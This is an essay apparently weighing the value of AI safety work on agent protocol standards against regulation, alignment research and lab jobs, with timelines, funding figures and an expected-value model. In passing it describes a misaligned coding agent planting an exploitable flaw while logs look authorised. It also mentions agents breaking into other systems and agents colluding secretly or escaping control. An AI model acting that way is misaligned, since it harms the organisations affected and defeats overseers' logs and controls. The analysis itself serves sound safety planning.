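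The EU then had to postpone the Act's main duties for high-risk systems because the standards were late. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but according to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved them to December 2027 and August 2028. The harms that the duties were meant to prevent can still occur in the meantime.

NIST is moving earlier than usual. Biometric Update reported Galluzzo as saying that standards are normally much more mature when the agency starts this kind of work. Even so, nine months after its paper on agent identity, NIST was still looking for baseline requirements.

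### Fifteen months to a charter

The IETF has discussed agent protocols since July 2025, and most of that time has gone into deciding what a working group should cover.

| Date | Event | Formal result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2025 | First presentation, in Madrid | Advice to keep holding side meetings |
| November 2025 | Side meeting in Montreal, with 125 people in the room and about as many online | None; organisers plan a charter |
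| 18 March 2026 | Coordination meeting in Shenzhen | None; not meant to form a group |
| 11 June 2026 | IETF approves the request for an agentproto session | Place on the Vienna agenda |
| 21 July 2026 | Session on DAWN, the discovery group, in Vienna | Charter reviewed but not adopted |
| 23 July 2026 | Session on agentproto in Vienna | Non-binding show of hands |
| 22 October 2026 | Date on DAWN's approved charter | Working group active |
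| 14–20 November 2026 | IETF 127 in San Francisco, with a session on audit | Draft charter up for discussion |

The Madrid proposal was for a way to find and address agents. Unofficial minutes of the *Dispatch Session* (2025) record concerns about its design and about the number of competing protocols. At the same session, a new working group was immediately recommended for an update to AS2, an ageing protocol for exchanging business documents. Amazon, IBM and Oracle supported the update. The IETF can evidently move quickly when companies already use a protocol and agree on what is wrong with it. Agent protocols didn't meet either condition in 2025.

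By March 2026 the proposal had become broader. In *AI Protocols*, Jennings, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026) listed sessions, ways to call a service, human involvement and tokens with limited access. They presented it at a coordination meeting that covered work inside and outside the IETF (Internet Society, *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*). One participant complained that the organisers had removed security as a topic, and the chairs encouraged speakers to cover it in their own presentations (notes in IETF, *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (CATALIST)*).

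DAWN got its charter three months after Vienna. The delay was partly about wording. An earlier draft confined discovery to "within a local network, within an organization, or between organizations", which covers nearly everything. In August, Roman Danyliw, one of the people who had to approve the text, blocked it because he couldn't see what limit that phrase set. The approved charter in IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) gives narrower cases, such as finding all the agents in a shop, or all of one organisation's agents if the searcher already has a trust relationship with it.

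DAWN's charter requires the group to protect discovery information against tampering. It excludes managing agents' identities and judging whether to trust them, though a later charter could add both. A safety participant who joined today to argue for lasting ownership would probably be told that the subject belongs elsewhere.

The status of agentproto is less clear. Hayes (2026), in *IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability*, wrongly reported that the IETF had chartered the group in July. The IETF minutes record only a show of hands and a plan to revise the charter, and Hayes's own article says the charter still had to be rewritten and sent to the IETF's leadership. DAWN's charter refers to agentproto as one of several "other WGs" working on related subjects, which may mean that the IETF has approved it since or that the drafters expected it to. Anyone planning to join should check the group's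 page first.

In its San Francisco session on audit, the IETF took up at least part of what people had asked for in Vienna. The agenda included how auditing differs from logging, and half an hour on the scope of a draft charter. If this group moved as fast as DAWN, it would have a charter in February 2027 and could then start on its standard.

The first draft of DAWN's charter, from August 2026, proposed sending the finished protocol to the IETF's leadership in December 2027, but the approved charter has no dates. Hayes (2026), in *IETF Defers DAWN Charter Despite 12 Drafts and Broad Industry Support*, counted 12 drafts on the subject, eight of them from July 2026. If one of those eight took the 2020 median time to reach publication, the IETF would publish it in September 2029.

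### The foundation route is faster, but slowing

In May 2026 the Linux Foundation launched DNS-AID, a project that lets agents find one another through the internet's domain name system. Its design was also an IETF draft, according to Techzine's *Infoblox and GoDaddy to identify AI agents via DNS*. The project came with working code, including a Python software kit and a command-line tool (Linux Foundation, 2026), so developers could build on it five months before DAWN had permission to write a standard for the same problem.

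MCP's maintainers published two versions between the Madrid presentation and DAWN's charter. A2A version 0.3 came out only three months after Google introduced the protocol, and it let companies sign their agent cards so that others could check who had issued them (AI Central). Adding this safety feature didn't require a charter.

MCP's maintainers also set up a working group on agents, which covers long-running tasks and may address gaps such as delegation. Model Context Protocol's *Agents Charter* dates from 4 August 2026, twelve days after the agentproto session in Vienna.

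People in Vienna knew about this difference in speed. Santosh Pallagatti pointed out that MCP and A2A already handled sessions and context at scale, and asked why their developers would rebuild them on an IETF protocol. Grace Rachmany asked how quickly the IETF could change course if it chose the wrong framework. In response to the general worry, Jonathan Rosenberg argued that MCP's trouble with sessions showed the need for a new protocol. He may be right about the engineering, but MCP's maintainers dealt with it five days later by removing sessions.

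But the foundation route is getting slower. The gaps between MCP's five versions were about five, three, five and eight months, and the next release, planned for March 2027, would come another eight months later. A proposal that misses the March release may have to wait until late 2027.

### What the forecasts imply

A faster route matters more if AI is going to change a great deal in the next few years. One measure of this change is the length of the tasks AI can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, puts the doubling time of this measure at 4 to 4.5 months. If that pace held, task length would double about nine times in the 1,170 days between an IETF draft and its publication. If AI could handle one-hour tasks when the draft appeared, it could handle tasks of 370 to 780 hours by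 publication. Over an eight-month gap between MCP versions, task length would grow only three- or fourfold.

Nobody knows whether the trend will hold for three more years, and longer tasks don't make every clause out of date. A rule that each agent must have a named owner applies equally whether the agent works for an hour or a month, but a rule that a person must approve each purchase may go out of date as tasks get longer.

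The more useful date for this decision is when AI research becomes highly automated, meaning that AI systems do most of the work of building better AI with little human direction. After that, agents could change faster than any committee can follow. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It may miss this target, but the target is only three months after the date in DAWN's first draft charter for submitting a protocol that covers only discovery.

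Other forecasts are much later. In July 2026, the community estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for forecasters with strong records, assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100. To meet its definition, AI would have to beat a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and AI research could become highly automated well before that. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. So 2047 and 2050 are better read as late estimates for highly automated AI research than as central ones.

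The table uses three possible dates for highly automated AI research. It assumes that somebody starts work on a new clause at the end of 2026 and that large companies don't oppose it.

| Route | 2028 | 2032 | After 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation specification, such as MCP | In one or two releases and in many new products; older servers lag | Widely deployed, with time to fix mistakes | Rewritten many times; only the parts that are hard to change remain |
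| IETF standard | A draft, perhaps with early users | Published around 2030 and partly deployed | Deployed if companies wanted it, and perhaps revised |
| Standard cited in law | Not written, or an early draft | Possibly published and cited, with little enforcement so far | In force, with court decisions behind it |

The last row allows about four years for drafting and official citation, because the European standards for the AI Act have already taken more than three. It also assumes that a suitable law exists. If legislators have to pass one first, a cited standard by 2032 looks unlikely.

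### Why short timelines hurt the formal route most

A formal standard produces most of its benefit at the end. Participants spend a year or more on a charter, then several years on drafts and review, and companies may not deploy the standard until after that. If the critical date comes before deployment, most of the effort is wasted, except for any drafts that people used early. A foundation publishes its specification in small pieces, so two years of work can already have protected some people.

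Long timelines favour the formal route, but only if its results last. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose companies deploy a clause in a foundation specification in 2027, and each year there is a 20% chance that a later version drops it. Companies don't deploy an IETF clause on the same subject until 2031, but it has only a 5% chance of being dropped each year.

| Chance that the clause is in use | 2028 | 2032 | 2045 |
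|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation clause, dropped at 20% a year | 80% | 33% | 2% |
| IETF clause, dropped at 5% a year | 0% | 95% | 49% |
| IETF clause, dropped at 20% a year | 0% | 80% | 4% |

If the IETF clause disappears as easily as the foundation clause, it will have almost no advantage in 2045. Nobody has measured how quickly safety clauses disappear. MCP's history suggests that an optional feature could disappear quickly, while email's history suggests that anything thousands of companies have built into their systems could disappear very slowly.

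Long timelines also give other people more time to do the work. If agents don't become very dangerous until 2045, somebody could write a good revocation clause in 2035, when they would know much more about how agents fail. A funder who expects long timelines can wait, except on the few choices that are hard to change later.

One reply to the argument from short timelines is that the critical date isn't a deadline for every kind of harm. Agents were already breaking into other organisations' systems in 2026, and a clause requiring their owners to be named could have helped then. People will also probably keep using some of today's protocols after AI research is automated, since even very capable agents will need some way to connect to banks and hospitals. This is a fair reply for clauses about ordinary accidents and misuse, but it is weaker for someone who works on standards mainly to prevent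 a catastrophe in the first months after the critical date.

The second reply is that AI could speed up standards work. It can already draft text, test implementations and summarise long mailing-list arguments. It could also rewrite old servers to support a new clause, which might greatly shorten deployment. But the IETF spent much of its fifteen months deciding what a group should cover, and Simcoe's study suggests that disputes over who benefits cause much of the delay after that. Faster drafting doesn't settle those disputes, and companies could use their own AI systems to produce objections and rival drafts more quickly.

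## Compare the work with jobs in AI companies, regulation and technical alignment

Even if a safety clause reaches companies in time, the person who spent two years on it might have prevented more harm in another job. The size of that loss depends on how few people work on AI safety and on whether someone good at standards work would also be good at the other jobs.

### How scarce people and money are

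*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the most detailed recent count of the field, estimates that there are about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The figure for each organisation is an intuitive guess based on its staff page, LinkedIn and published work.

The true number is probably higher than the 1,100 people counted in 2025. One reader noticed that revisions kept raising the figures for past years, and inferred that the technical count of 600 might really be 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200. The author replied that a change of method explained part of the pattern. The count may also leave out many employees of AI companies who work on safety only part of the time. Even so, the field is very small. The technical side has been growing by about 21% a year and the non-technical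 side by 30%, which would bring the total to about 1,400 by late 2026. Ten people moving to agent standards would be less than 1% of that total.

Funding is growing much faster. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives rough figures for eleven funders, totaling about $550 million for 2025 and almost $1.8 billion expected for 2026, with some double counting because funders give to one another.

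A funder can therefore easily afford a standards project, but people to do the work and assess the grant are scarce. *AI Safety Is Extremely Bottlenecked on Grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, estimates that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. If a $200,000 standards proposal takes as long to assess as a $2 million one, it has to do about ten times as much good per dollar to be an equally good use of the grantmaker's time.

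Anyone writing a recruitment post has a reason to make the shortage sound severe. One commenter doubted the shortage and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The reply was that some of those uses would do good, but not enough to meet the funder's standard, and that others still needed someone to assess them.

### What career advisers and funders recommend

The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours recommends AI policy work to people with technical backgrounds. Its review *Technical governance* describes such people as badly undersupplied and mentions security standards for advanced models and NIST's technical standards. Its review *AI policy and strategy research* mentions NIST's work on standards for measuring what AI can do. Neither review mentions agent protocols.

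Some funders have invited work related to agent standards. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, invited work on "technical safety and security standards for AI developers". AISF's *AI Agent Evals RFP* offered up to $500,000 for projects, including research on agent infrastructure. Foresight Institute's *Coordination and accountability* invites projects on monitoring agents and on open protocols for coordination among them.

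Employers also hire people for standards work. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* has listed a job for a senior standards manager at Google DeepMind. Other Effective Altruism listings include a post drafting security standards for AI infrastructure at an organisation called Security Level 5, paying $140,000 to $200,000, and one at SaferAI for a researcher to revise texts on risk management and model evaluation for international standards bodies. These jobs are mostly about how developers test and secure AI, which was also the subject of the earlier calls for standards work.

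The absence of agent protocols from these lists is only weak evidence against working on protocols. The advisers and funders aren't independent, since Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder. The absence may also just mean that nobody has made a good proposal. In *Help Us Find Founders for New AI Safety Projects*, Coefficient Giving suggested that most helpful activities have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders don't receive promising applications.

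### Work inside AI companies

People inside an AI company can change its most capable systems directly. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In late September, after another incident, OpenAI said it would pause other training of its most capable models and any use of them with tools, the Press Trust of India reported.

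No agent standard could have stopped a company from training a model. It's harder to say what one more safety employee would have added, because the pauses came after incidents, when managers were under pressure to act anyway. But OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, so its technical staff have real influence on what happens next. A safety participant negotiating a token format with a dozen companies has no comparable influence.

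Outsiders may soon get some of this access too. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed on 12 September to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators will need technical skills that are already in short supply. Qureshi (2026), summarising an interview with Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, reports that the evaluation group METR has about 30 potentially valuable projects but enough staff for only one or two a quarter. At that pace, METR would need about four to eight years to finish them.

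The main objection to working at an AI company is that it exists to make AI more capable. Some people in AI safety advise engineers never to take such a job, because nobody has yet solved alignment and faster progress leaves less time to do so. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* takes a more favourable view of some roles, since the companies do much of the important safety, governance and security work. The objection is much weaker against a safety researcher whose results the company uses than against an engineer on a general product team.

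### Regulation

Regulation binds companies that would ignore a voluntary standard. The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025, and Meta refused to sign it. The AI Act's duties apply to Meta anyway, and the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

US states have passed binding laws as well. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. An Illinois law, in force since August 2025, bars companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional and carries fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

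These laws also have limits. A $1 million penalty is small for a company with billions in revenue. California and New York mainly require developers to disclose what they do, and neither law settles how one company's agent proves its authority to another company. But the laws are legally binding, which Do Not Track was not. Someone who works on safety in a standards group, and has a good clause but no way to make companies follow it, might do more good by working on a law.

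Technical people are useful here because a small detail can defeat a rule. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the United States restricting exports of AI chips whose performance exceeded a threshold in October 2022. Within months, Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a chip with the same underlying design but one specification changed just enough to fall below the threshold.

In regulation, as in standards, it is hard to prove who made a difference. Experts told 80,000 Hours that much research on AI governance may turn out to be useless. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* adds that policy roles there carry a higher risk of accidental harm than most governance work. A bad law is harder to ignore than a bad standard, so regulation's extra power can do more harm as well as more good.

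### Technical alignment, and what happens if AI does it

Technical alignment deals with the cause of the problem, which is an agent's harmful goals. A standard can't correct those goals, but it can limit the damage and help people find the agent's owner. Suppose a company lets an agent write code, gives it narrow permissions and records its owner's name. If the agent is misaligned, it could still leave a flaw in the code to exploit later, and every log entry would show an authorised agent doing its job.

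Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will scale up alignment research. According to Longterm Wiki's *AI Standards Lab*, Open Philanthropy recommended $200,000 for the AI Standards Lab, which is 800 times less. The difference reflects the funder's judgement more than any measured result, and the Standards Lab had only about two people to pay. Alignment research may also fail, or produce methods too late to use, which is a reason to keep some people working on ways to contain agents that nobody fully trusts.

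AI may soon do much of this research, and people disagree about whether that makes a human researcher's time more or less valuable. Todd estimates that once AI can do AI research, each company could run the equivalent of about ten million researchers. If 1% of them worked on alignment, one company would have 100,000, compared with the 600 people counted in 2025. A year of one person's ordinary research would then add very little, and that person might do more good through work that AI can't easily speed up, such as persuading rival companies to agree.

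The opposite view is that the work of those 100,000 is useful only if people can trust it. Say people can check and use 10% of it, and early human work on checking raises this to 11%. The gain is worth 1,000 researcher-years every year, more than the whole technical field of 2025 could do. These percentages are invented, but they show how both sides can be right about different people. Someone working on how to check automated research has very little reason to leave it for standards, while someone whose experiments an AI could repeat next year has a better reason to move, though they may lack the patience for a working group.

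### Two objections to the earlier calls

Cihon himself made one of the most serious objections to standards work when he commented on O'Keefe and colleagues' post that standards have difficulty influencing the leading developers. Standards usually spread good practice from the leaders to everyone else, which raises the minimum but doesn't help the leaders with a problem they haven't solved. He thought this was a challenge for alignment, though not an insurmountable one, and suggested that people concerned about alignment might set up their own standards body.

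Another commenter worried that standards could do harm. They argued that a developer who wanted to be safe would have to go beyond any standard, so complying with its detailed clauses would be a distraction. The most responsible developers might slow down to comply, and one that didn't care could win the race.

Someone who works on standards and admitted to being biased replied that leading developers would have the resources to comply and would face enough public scrutiny to want to. They cited the web's shared protocols as a success. The worried commenter answered that those protocols had led to countless security flaws, which people had patched afterwards. A third participant didn't expect standards to solve alignment, but thought they could limit how quickly an agent escapes human control and give countries a basis for monitoring one another.

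Nobody in either discussion gave much evidence that standards prevent harm with little effort. When a reader of *Supporting global coordination in AI development* asked for historical cases, someone cited energy-efficiency standards, some of which began in a single country and spread. They are a respectable precedent, but they also save users money, which safety clauses often don't.

Both objections apply differently to agent standards. Anthropic and Google wrote the first versions of MCP and A2A, so leading companies already follow these standards. Cihon's point still holds for what leading companies do before release, such as the internal test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

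A clause slows down only the responsible companies if the others can skip it. If fast revocation is optional, a careless company can gain time on a careful competitor by leaving it out. If the large services turn away every agent that lacks it, both companies have to add it. So the second objection is a good reason to avoid optional clauses that take a lot of work to meet, but a weaker reason to avoid agent standards altogether.

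### How a standard gets into law

Standards and regulation are often parts of the same job. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Companies still need to know which events to record and in what form, which a standard can specify.

To settle this, the Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard. Experts from the national bodies write a draft, the public can comment on it, and the national bodies normally vote on it. The Commission then checks the text against the law and, if it is satisfied, publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard are then presumed to comply. A company may choose another method, but it must show that the method complies. If no suitable standard appears, the Commission can adopt its own specifications.

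MCP and IETF documents can't get this status directly, because EU law reserves it for standards from three European bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Someone who wanted the AI Act to support a named owner for each agent would have to get the idea into a European standard, which could build on an IETF one. Government contracts are an easier route, because the Commission can approve outside specifications for public buyers to cite, as it did in 2014 for IPv6 and DKIM.

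The code of practice that Meta refused to sign is also a temporary substitute for a standard. Until a European standard is ready, developers of general-purpose models can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The people who write that standard could keep the code's safety measures or weaken them. People working on AI safety who know how standards bodies work would be very useful in helping to write it, probably more useful than in most discussions of agent protocols.

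A 1995 US law requires federal agencies to use standards from consensus bodies where practical instead of writing their own. To make a standard binding, an agency proposes a rule that names a particular edition, takes public comments and gets approval from the Office of the Federal Register to incorporate that edition by reference. Later editions have no legal force until the agency changes the rule. This process would suit MCP badly, because an agency that spent two years on a rule might require a version that companies had stopped using. The agency would do better to require a result, such as a traceable owner for every agent, and accept the standard as one way to achieve it.

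The choice of venue affects this too. Under federal policy, a consensus body should be open and balanced and should hear appeals. The IETF fits that description more easily than a project where a few maintainers make the decisions, although agencies may use standards from bodies that don't fit it if they have good reason.

States can give a standard legal weight without requiring companies to follow it. California requires large developers to explain how they build national and international standards into their safety frameworks. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a legal defence after a data breach if their security programme follows a recognised framework, such as NIST's. A state could offer a similar defence to companies whose agents have a named owner, which would partly answer the worry that naming an owner only creates liability.

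Government AI safety institutes could help connect standards with law. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that they have technical staff, official standing, foreign contacts and the ability to bring domestic experts together. Of the three possible groups of countries the paper compares, a small group of like-minded countries could respond quickly but would have little legitimacy elsewhere, while a global committee would have more legitimacy but less speed and expertise. The paper assigns interface and networking standards, which include agent protocols, to the global committee because they benefit from wide participation.

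That advice now looks worse for agents, because companies adopted MCP and A2A without waiting for a global committee. An institute would probably contribute more by testing products. If it found that half of the services advertised as supporting revocation still accepted revoked tokens, regulators and buyers could use the result immediately, and the people writing the next version of the standard would know what to fix.

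### Who would really move

Protocol engineers who work on agent standards would rarely have become alignment researchers instead. Someone who has spent fifteen years on OAuth can be very good at finding the flaw in a delegation scheme but have no particular talent for studying how models form goals.

Suppose an alignment researcher would do 10 units of good a year in research and 5 in standards, while an identity engineer would do 1 in research and 4 in standards. The researcher is better at both jobs, but would do 5 fewer units of good a year in standards than in research, while the engineer would do 3 more.

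But the engineer may have a better alternative than research. 80,000 Hours lists AI security among its career paths, and Coefficient Giving has named gaps in AI companies' information security as a priority. If the engineer would otherwise do 6 units of good by protecting an AI company's models from theft, moving to standards work loses 2 units. If the engineer would otherwise stay in an ordinary job at a bank, the move gains nearly all 4. So a funder should ask each candidate what they would do without the grant. The ratings in the table are judgements.

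| Person | Likely best alternative in AI safety | What the field gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol or identity engineer | AI security, or no safety work at all | Little, unless the engineer would have moved into AI security |
| Technical policy specialist | Evaluations, audits or advising a government | A lot, because employers can't fill these posts |
| Alignment researcher | Alignment research | A lot, especially if the work is on checking automated research |
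| Lawyer with experience of regulation | Drafting or enforcing AI laws | Some, though less if the standard is meant to support a law |
| Grantmaker | Finding and assessing other projects | A great deal for full-time work |

Standards work competes for staff more with regulation than with alignment research. 80,000 Hours reports that people who can connect technical and political discussions are among the most useful in governance, and that many roles need less technical depth than applicants assume. These policy specialists would also be good at explaining safety concerns to a standards working group.

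Researchers can make some contributions to standards without leaving research. Cihon suggested that AI companies, like other large firms, employ a few people to follow standards bodies. Those people could bring a researcher to a single meeting or circulate a draft for comments. If an alignment researcher spent two days checking a clause on agents that secretly work together, that would take about 1% of their working year.

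## Put numbers on the decision

Multiplying the probabilities that a safety clause passes each required step gives a rough estimate of the work's value. All the inputs are assumptions chosen to show the method. Nobody has measured them, and the history of earlier standards narrows their plausible range only a little.

Suppose a safety participant spends two years full-time trying to get a clause on lasting ownership into an agent standard.

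share of total risk removed = Δp × a × c × k × s

Δp is the probability that the participant adds to the clause getting into the text. If the clause had a 10% chance anyway and has a 20% chance with the participant's help, Δp is 0.1. Next come the chances that companies adopt the specification (a), that they build the clause and leave it switched on (c), and that later versions keep it (k). Finally, s is the share of all severe risk from AI that the clause removes if everything else goes right. A middle case might be

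0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0001

The two person-years of work remove 100 millionths of the total risk, or 50 millionths per person-year.

### What the two years have to beat

As a benchmark, suppose 1,000 people, slightly fewer than the whole AI safety field in 2025, remove 10% of the risk in five years. They average 0.1 / 5,000 = 0.00002, or 20 millionths of the risk, per person-year. Two person-years of their work would therefore remove 40 millionths, compared with 100 millionths for the standards project. If the other four inputs are right, the project would match the benchmark at a Δp of 0.04.

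This benchmark is an average, but someone choosing a job needs to know how much one more person would add. A reader of *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*, a 2022 estimate by Jordan Taylor, pointed out that the two differ. If 1,000 people have some chance of averting a disaster, 500 people probably have much more than half that chance, so people who join later add less than the average.

Two forum posts from 2026 give lower figures. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* assumes that each doubling of all the research done so far cuts the risk by 5%, and puts the field's total at about 15,000 researcher-years. One more year then removes about

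0.05 / (15,000 × ln 2) ≈ 0.0000048

or 4.8 millionths. The post also guesses that 70% of a newcomer's contribution would have happened anyway, which leaves 1.4. These inputs are weak. The 5% came from a forum comment, and the post's author, a first-year university student, has since admitted two wrong figures elsewhere in the post and thinks there are probably more. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* is openly a rough sketch. Its middle case gives 2,500 researchers a 50% chance of cutting the risk by 5% in five years. Its low case gives 10,000 researchers a 1% chance of cutting it by 1% in twenty.

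| Assumption about other safety work | Millionths per person-year | Break-even Δp |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative benchmark | 20 | 4% |
| 5% less risk per doubling of research | 4.8 | 1% |
| The same, counting only the 30% that is counterfactual | 1.4 | 0.3% |
| Rough sketch, middle case | 2 | 0.4% |
| Rough sketch, low case | 0.0005 | 0.0001% |

The lower rows favor standards work because they combine pessimism about other safety work with optimism about one clause. If each person-year removes 20 millionths of the risk, the field needs 500 person-years to remove 1%, the same reduction assumed for a working clause in the middle case. At 2 millionths, it needs 5,000. Someone who thinks the risk is that hard to reduce has little reason to believe that naming agents' owners would reduce it by 1%. If they also divide s by 10, the break-even Δp returns to 4%.

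### How far the inputs can move the answer

The next table changes one of the five inputs at a time and leaves the others at their middle values, except in the last row, where all five change together. Two years of benchmark work are worth 40 millionths.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Result at low (millionths) | Result at high (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δp, added chance of entering the text | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 20 | 300 |
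| a, adoption | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 60 | 140 |
| c, implementation | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 50 | 175 |
| k, persistence | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 40 | 160 |
| s, share of risk removed | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 10 | 300 |
| All five | | | | 0.24 | 3,528 |

The project is worth less than a hundredth of the benchmark in the low case and almost 90 times the benchmark in the high case, a difference of a factor of about 15,000. Neither set of inputs is absurd, so multiplying the inputs can't settle whether the project is worth more than the benchmark.

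In the table, only Δp and s can push the project below the benchmark on their own, so those are the inputs worth arguing about. Adoption matters less than the attention it gets would suggest, at least within these ranges.

The break-even figure also makes the project's advantage look more secure than it is. Baxter, Raich and Dillon-Merrill (2021) explain in *Addressing Uncertainty in Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a paper for the US health department, that break-even analysis examines one variable at a time and works best when only one value is missing. Here all five inputs are missing. The project loses its advantage if Δp alone falls by 60%, but also if each of the five inputs falls by only 17%, because their product then falls by 60% too.

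A single middle estimate also ignores uncertainty, because multiplying best guesses treats each one as certain. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) identifies this problem in estimates of how common intelligent life is. In its toy example, the chance of intelligent life arising at a star is the product of nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is set at 0.1, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 with intelligent life, and there is practically no chance that it has none. If the factors can vary over their ranges, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

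We can do the same exercise for the clause if we assume that each range in the table has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and that the inputs are independent and each follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The product then has a 90% chance of lying between about 2.6 and 320 millionths. This range is much narrower than 0.24 to 3,528 because five independent inputs will rarely all be bad or all be good. The average is about 85 millionths, but the median is only 29. The project is therefore worth twice the benchmark on average, but has only about a 41% chance of beating it.

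That average depends heavily on rare, very good outcomes. Lowering the top of the range for s from 3% to 1% brings it down to about 37 millionths, just under the benchmark. In a model that the research organisation Rethink Priorities published in 2023 to compare charitable projects, much of the expected value, even of fairly ordinary projects, also came from unlikely combinations of extreme inputs. The result can therefore depend on the limits people set for uncertain inputs, often somewhat arbitrarily.

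### When the inputs move together

The inputs probably aren't independent. If companies want a clause, they are more likely to adopt the specification, build the clause and keep it. Suppose there is an even chance that companies want it. If they do, a, c and k are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8. If they don't, the values are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. The averages are the same as in the middle case, but the chance that all three steps succeed rises from 0.1 to

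(0.448 + 0.004) / 2 = 0.226

With Δp at 0.1, the project would be worth 226 millionths instead of 100.

But a safety participant adds little to a clause that companies already want. Say Δp is 0.02 when companies want the clause and 0.18 when they don't. It still averages 0.1, but the estimate becomes

(0.02 × 0.448 + 0.18 × 0.004) / 2 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000048

This is 48 millionths, barely above the benchmark of 40. The participant now has the most influence over clauses that companies will ignore. Companies' acceptance of a clause may also be linked to s, since they tend to accept clauses more readily when those clauses ask less of them, and such clauses usually remove less risk.

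Rethink Priorities' model also treats its inputs as independent, and the organisation warns that the missing correlations "may be decisive". For agent standards, the correlation between Δp and what companies want seems the most worrying, because it is very plausible and halves the value.

### The chance of doing harm

So far, the calculation assumes that the worst possible result is wasted time. A commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* thought its model's biggest omission was the possibility that safety research does net harm, for instance by making AI easier to sell. The author suggested assuming a 90% chance that safety work lowers the risk and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount, which would reduce the estimate by only a fifth.

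Standards work may need a larger correction, because the conditions for harm are easier to meet than the conditions for benefit. In the middle case, once the clause is in the text, there is a 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1 chance that everything goes right. There is a 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 chance that companies adopt the specification but don't properly implement the clause. That could give their customers false assurance. If h is the share by which false assurance raises the total risk, the formula becomes

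net share removed = Δp × [a × c × k × s − a × (1 − c) × h]

A working clause removes 1% of the risk. If false assurance adds 0.2%, the project's net benefit falls to 40 millionths, which just matches the benchmark. At about 0.33% the benefit is gone, and above that the work is harmful. A conformance test would make the good outcome more likely and the bad one less likely. If it raised c from 0.4 to 0.7, the good outcome would have a probability of 0.175 and the bad one 0.15.

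The formula still leaves out the harm from faster deployment of unreliable agents, which would come with high values of a and c. Rethink Priorities allows for projects that backfire. When it counted a long future, its average for projects to reduce extinction risk kept switching between positive and negative, even with 150,000 simulated runs. Anyone unsure whether better standards speed up dangerous deployment should also be unsure whether this estimate is positive or negative.

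### What a short trial is worth

Before deciding whether to commit two years, the participant could run a short trial, which could show how responsive the venue is. The trial's value depends on how often its result would change the decision. Baxter and colleagues repeat an example from work for Health Canada, in which a regulator doesn't know whether people's exposure to a toxin is high, medium or low. Each level is equally likely, and pollution controls are worth having unless exposure is low. A database of exposures is worth 16.7 units because it would save the regulator from imposing controls at a loss in one case out of three.

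For the clause, suppose the venue has a 25% chance of being responsive, in which case Δp is 0.15, and a 75% chance of being unresponsive, in which case Δp is 0.01. This example keeps the other inputs at their middle values and omits the harm term. Two years are worth 150 millionths in a responsive venue and 10 in an unresponsive one. The same two years would have produced 40 millionths elsewhere, so the participant gains 110 millionths if the venue is responsive and loses 30 if it isn't.

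Committing the two years at once gives

0.25 × 110 − 0.75 × 30 = 5 millionths

or 0.000005 more than the benchmark. The alternative is a trial of 0.2 person-years, about ten weeks, which costs 4 millionths of other work. If the trial reveals which kind of venue it is, the participant commits only to a responsive one:

0.25 × 110 − 4 = 23.5 millionths

The gain is now 0.0000235, almost five times as large, and nearly all the improvement comes from avoiding two years in the wrong venue. With these payoffs, the trial is the best choice when the chance of a responsive venue is between about 4% and 87%. Below that range, it is better not to participate, and above it, to start without a trial.

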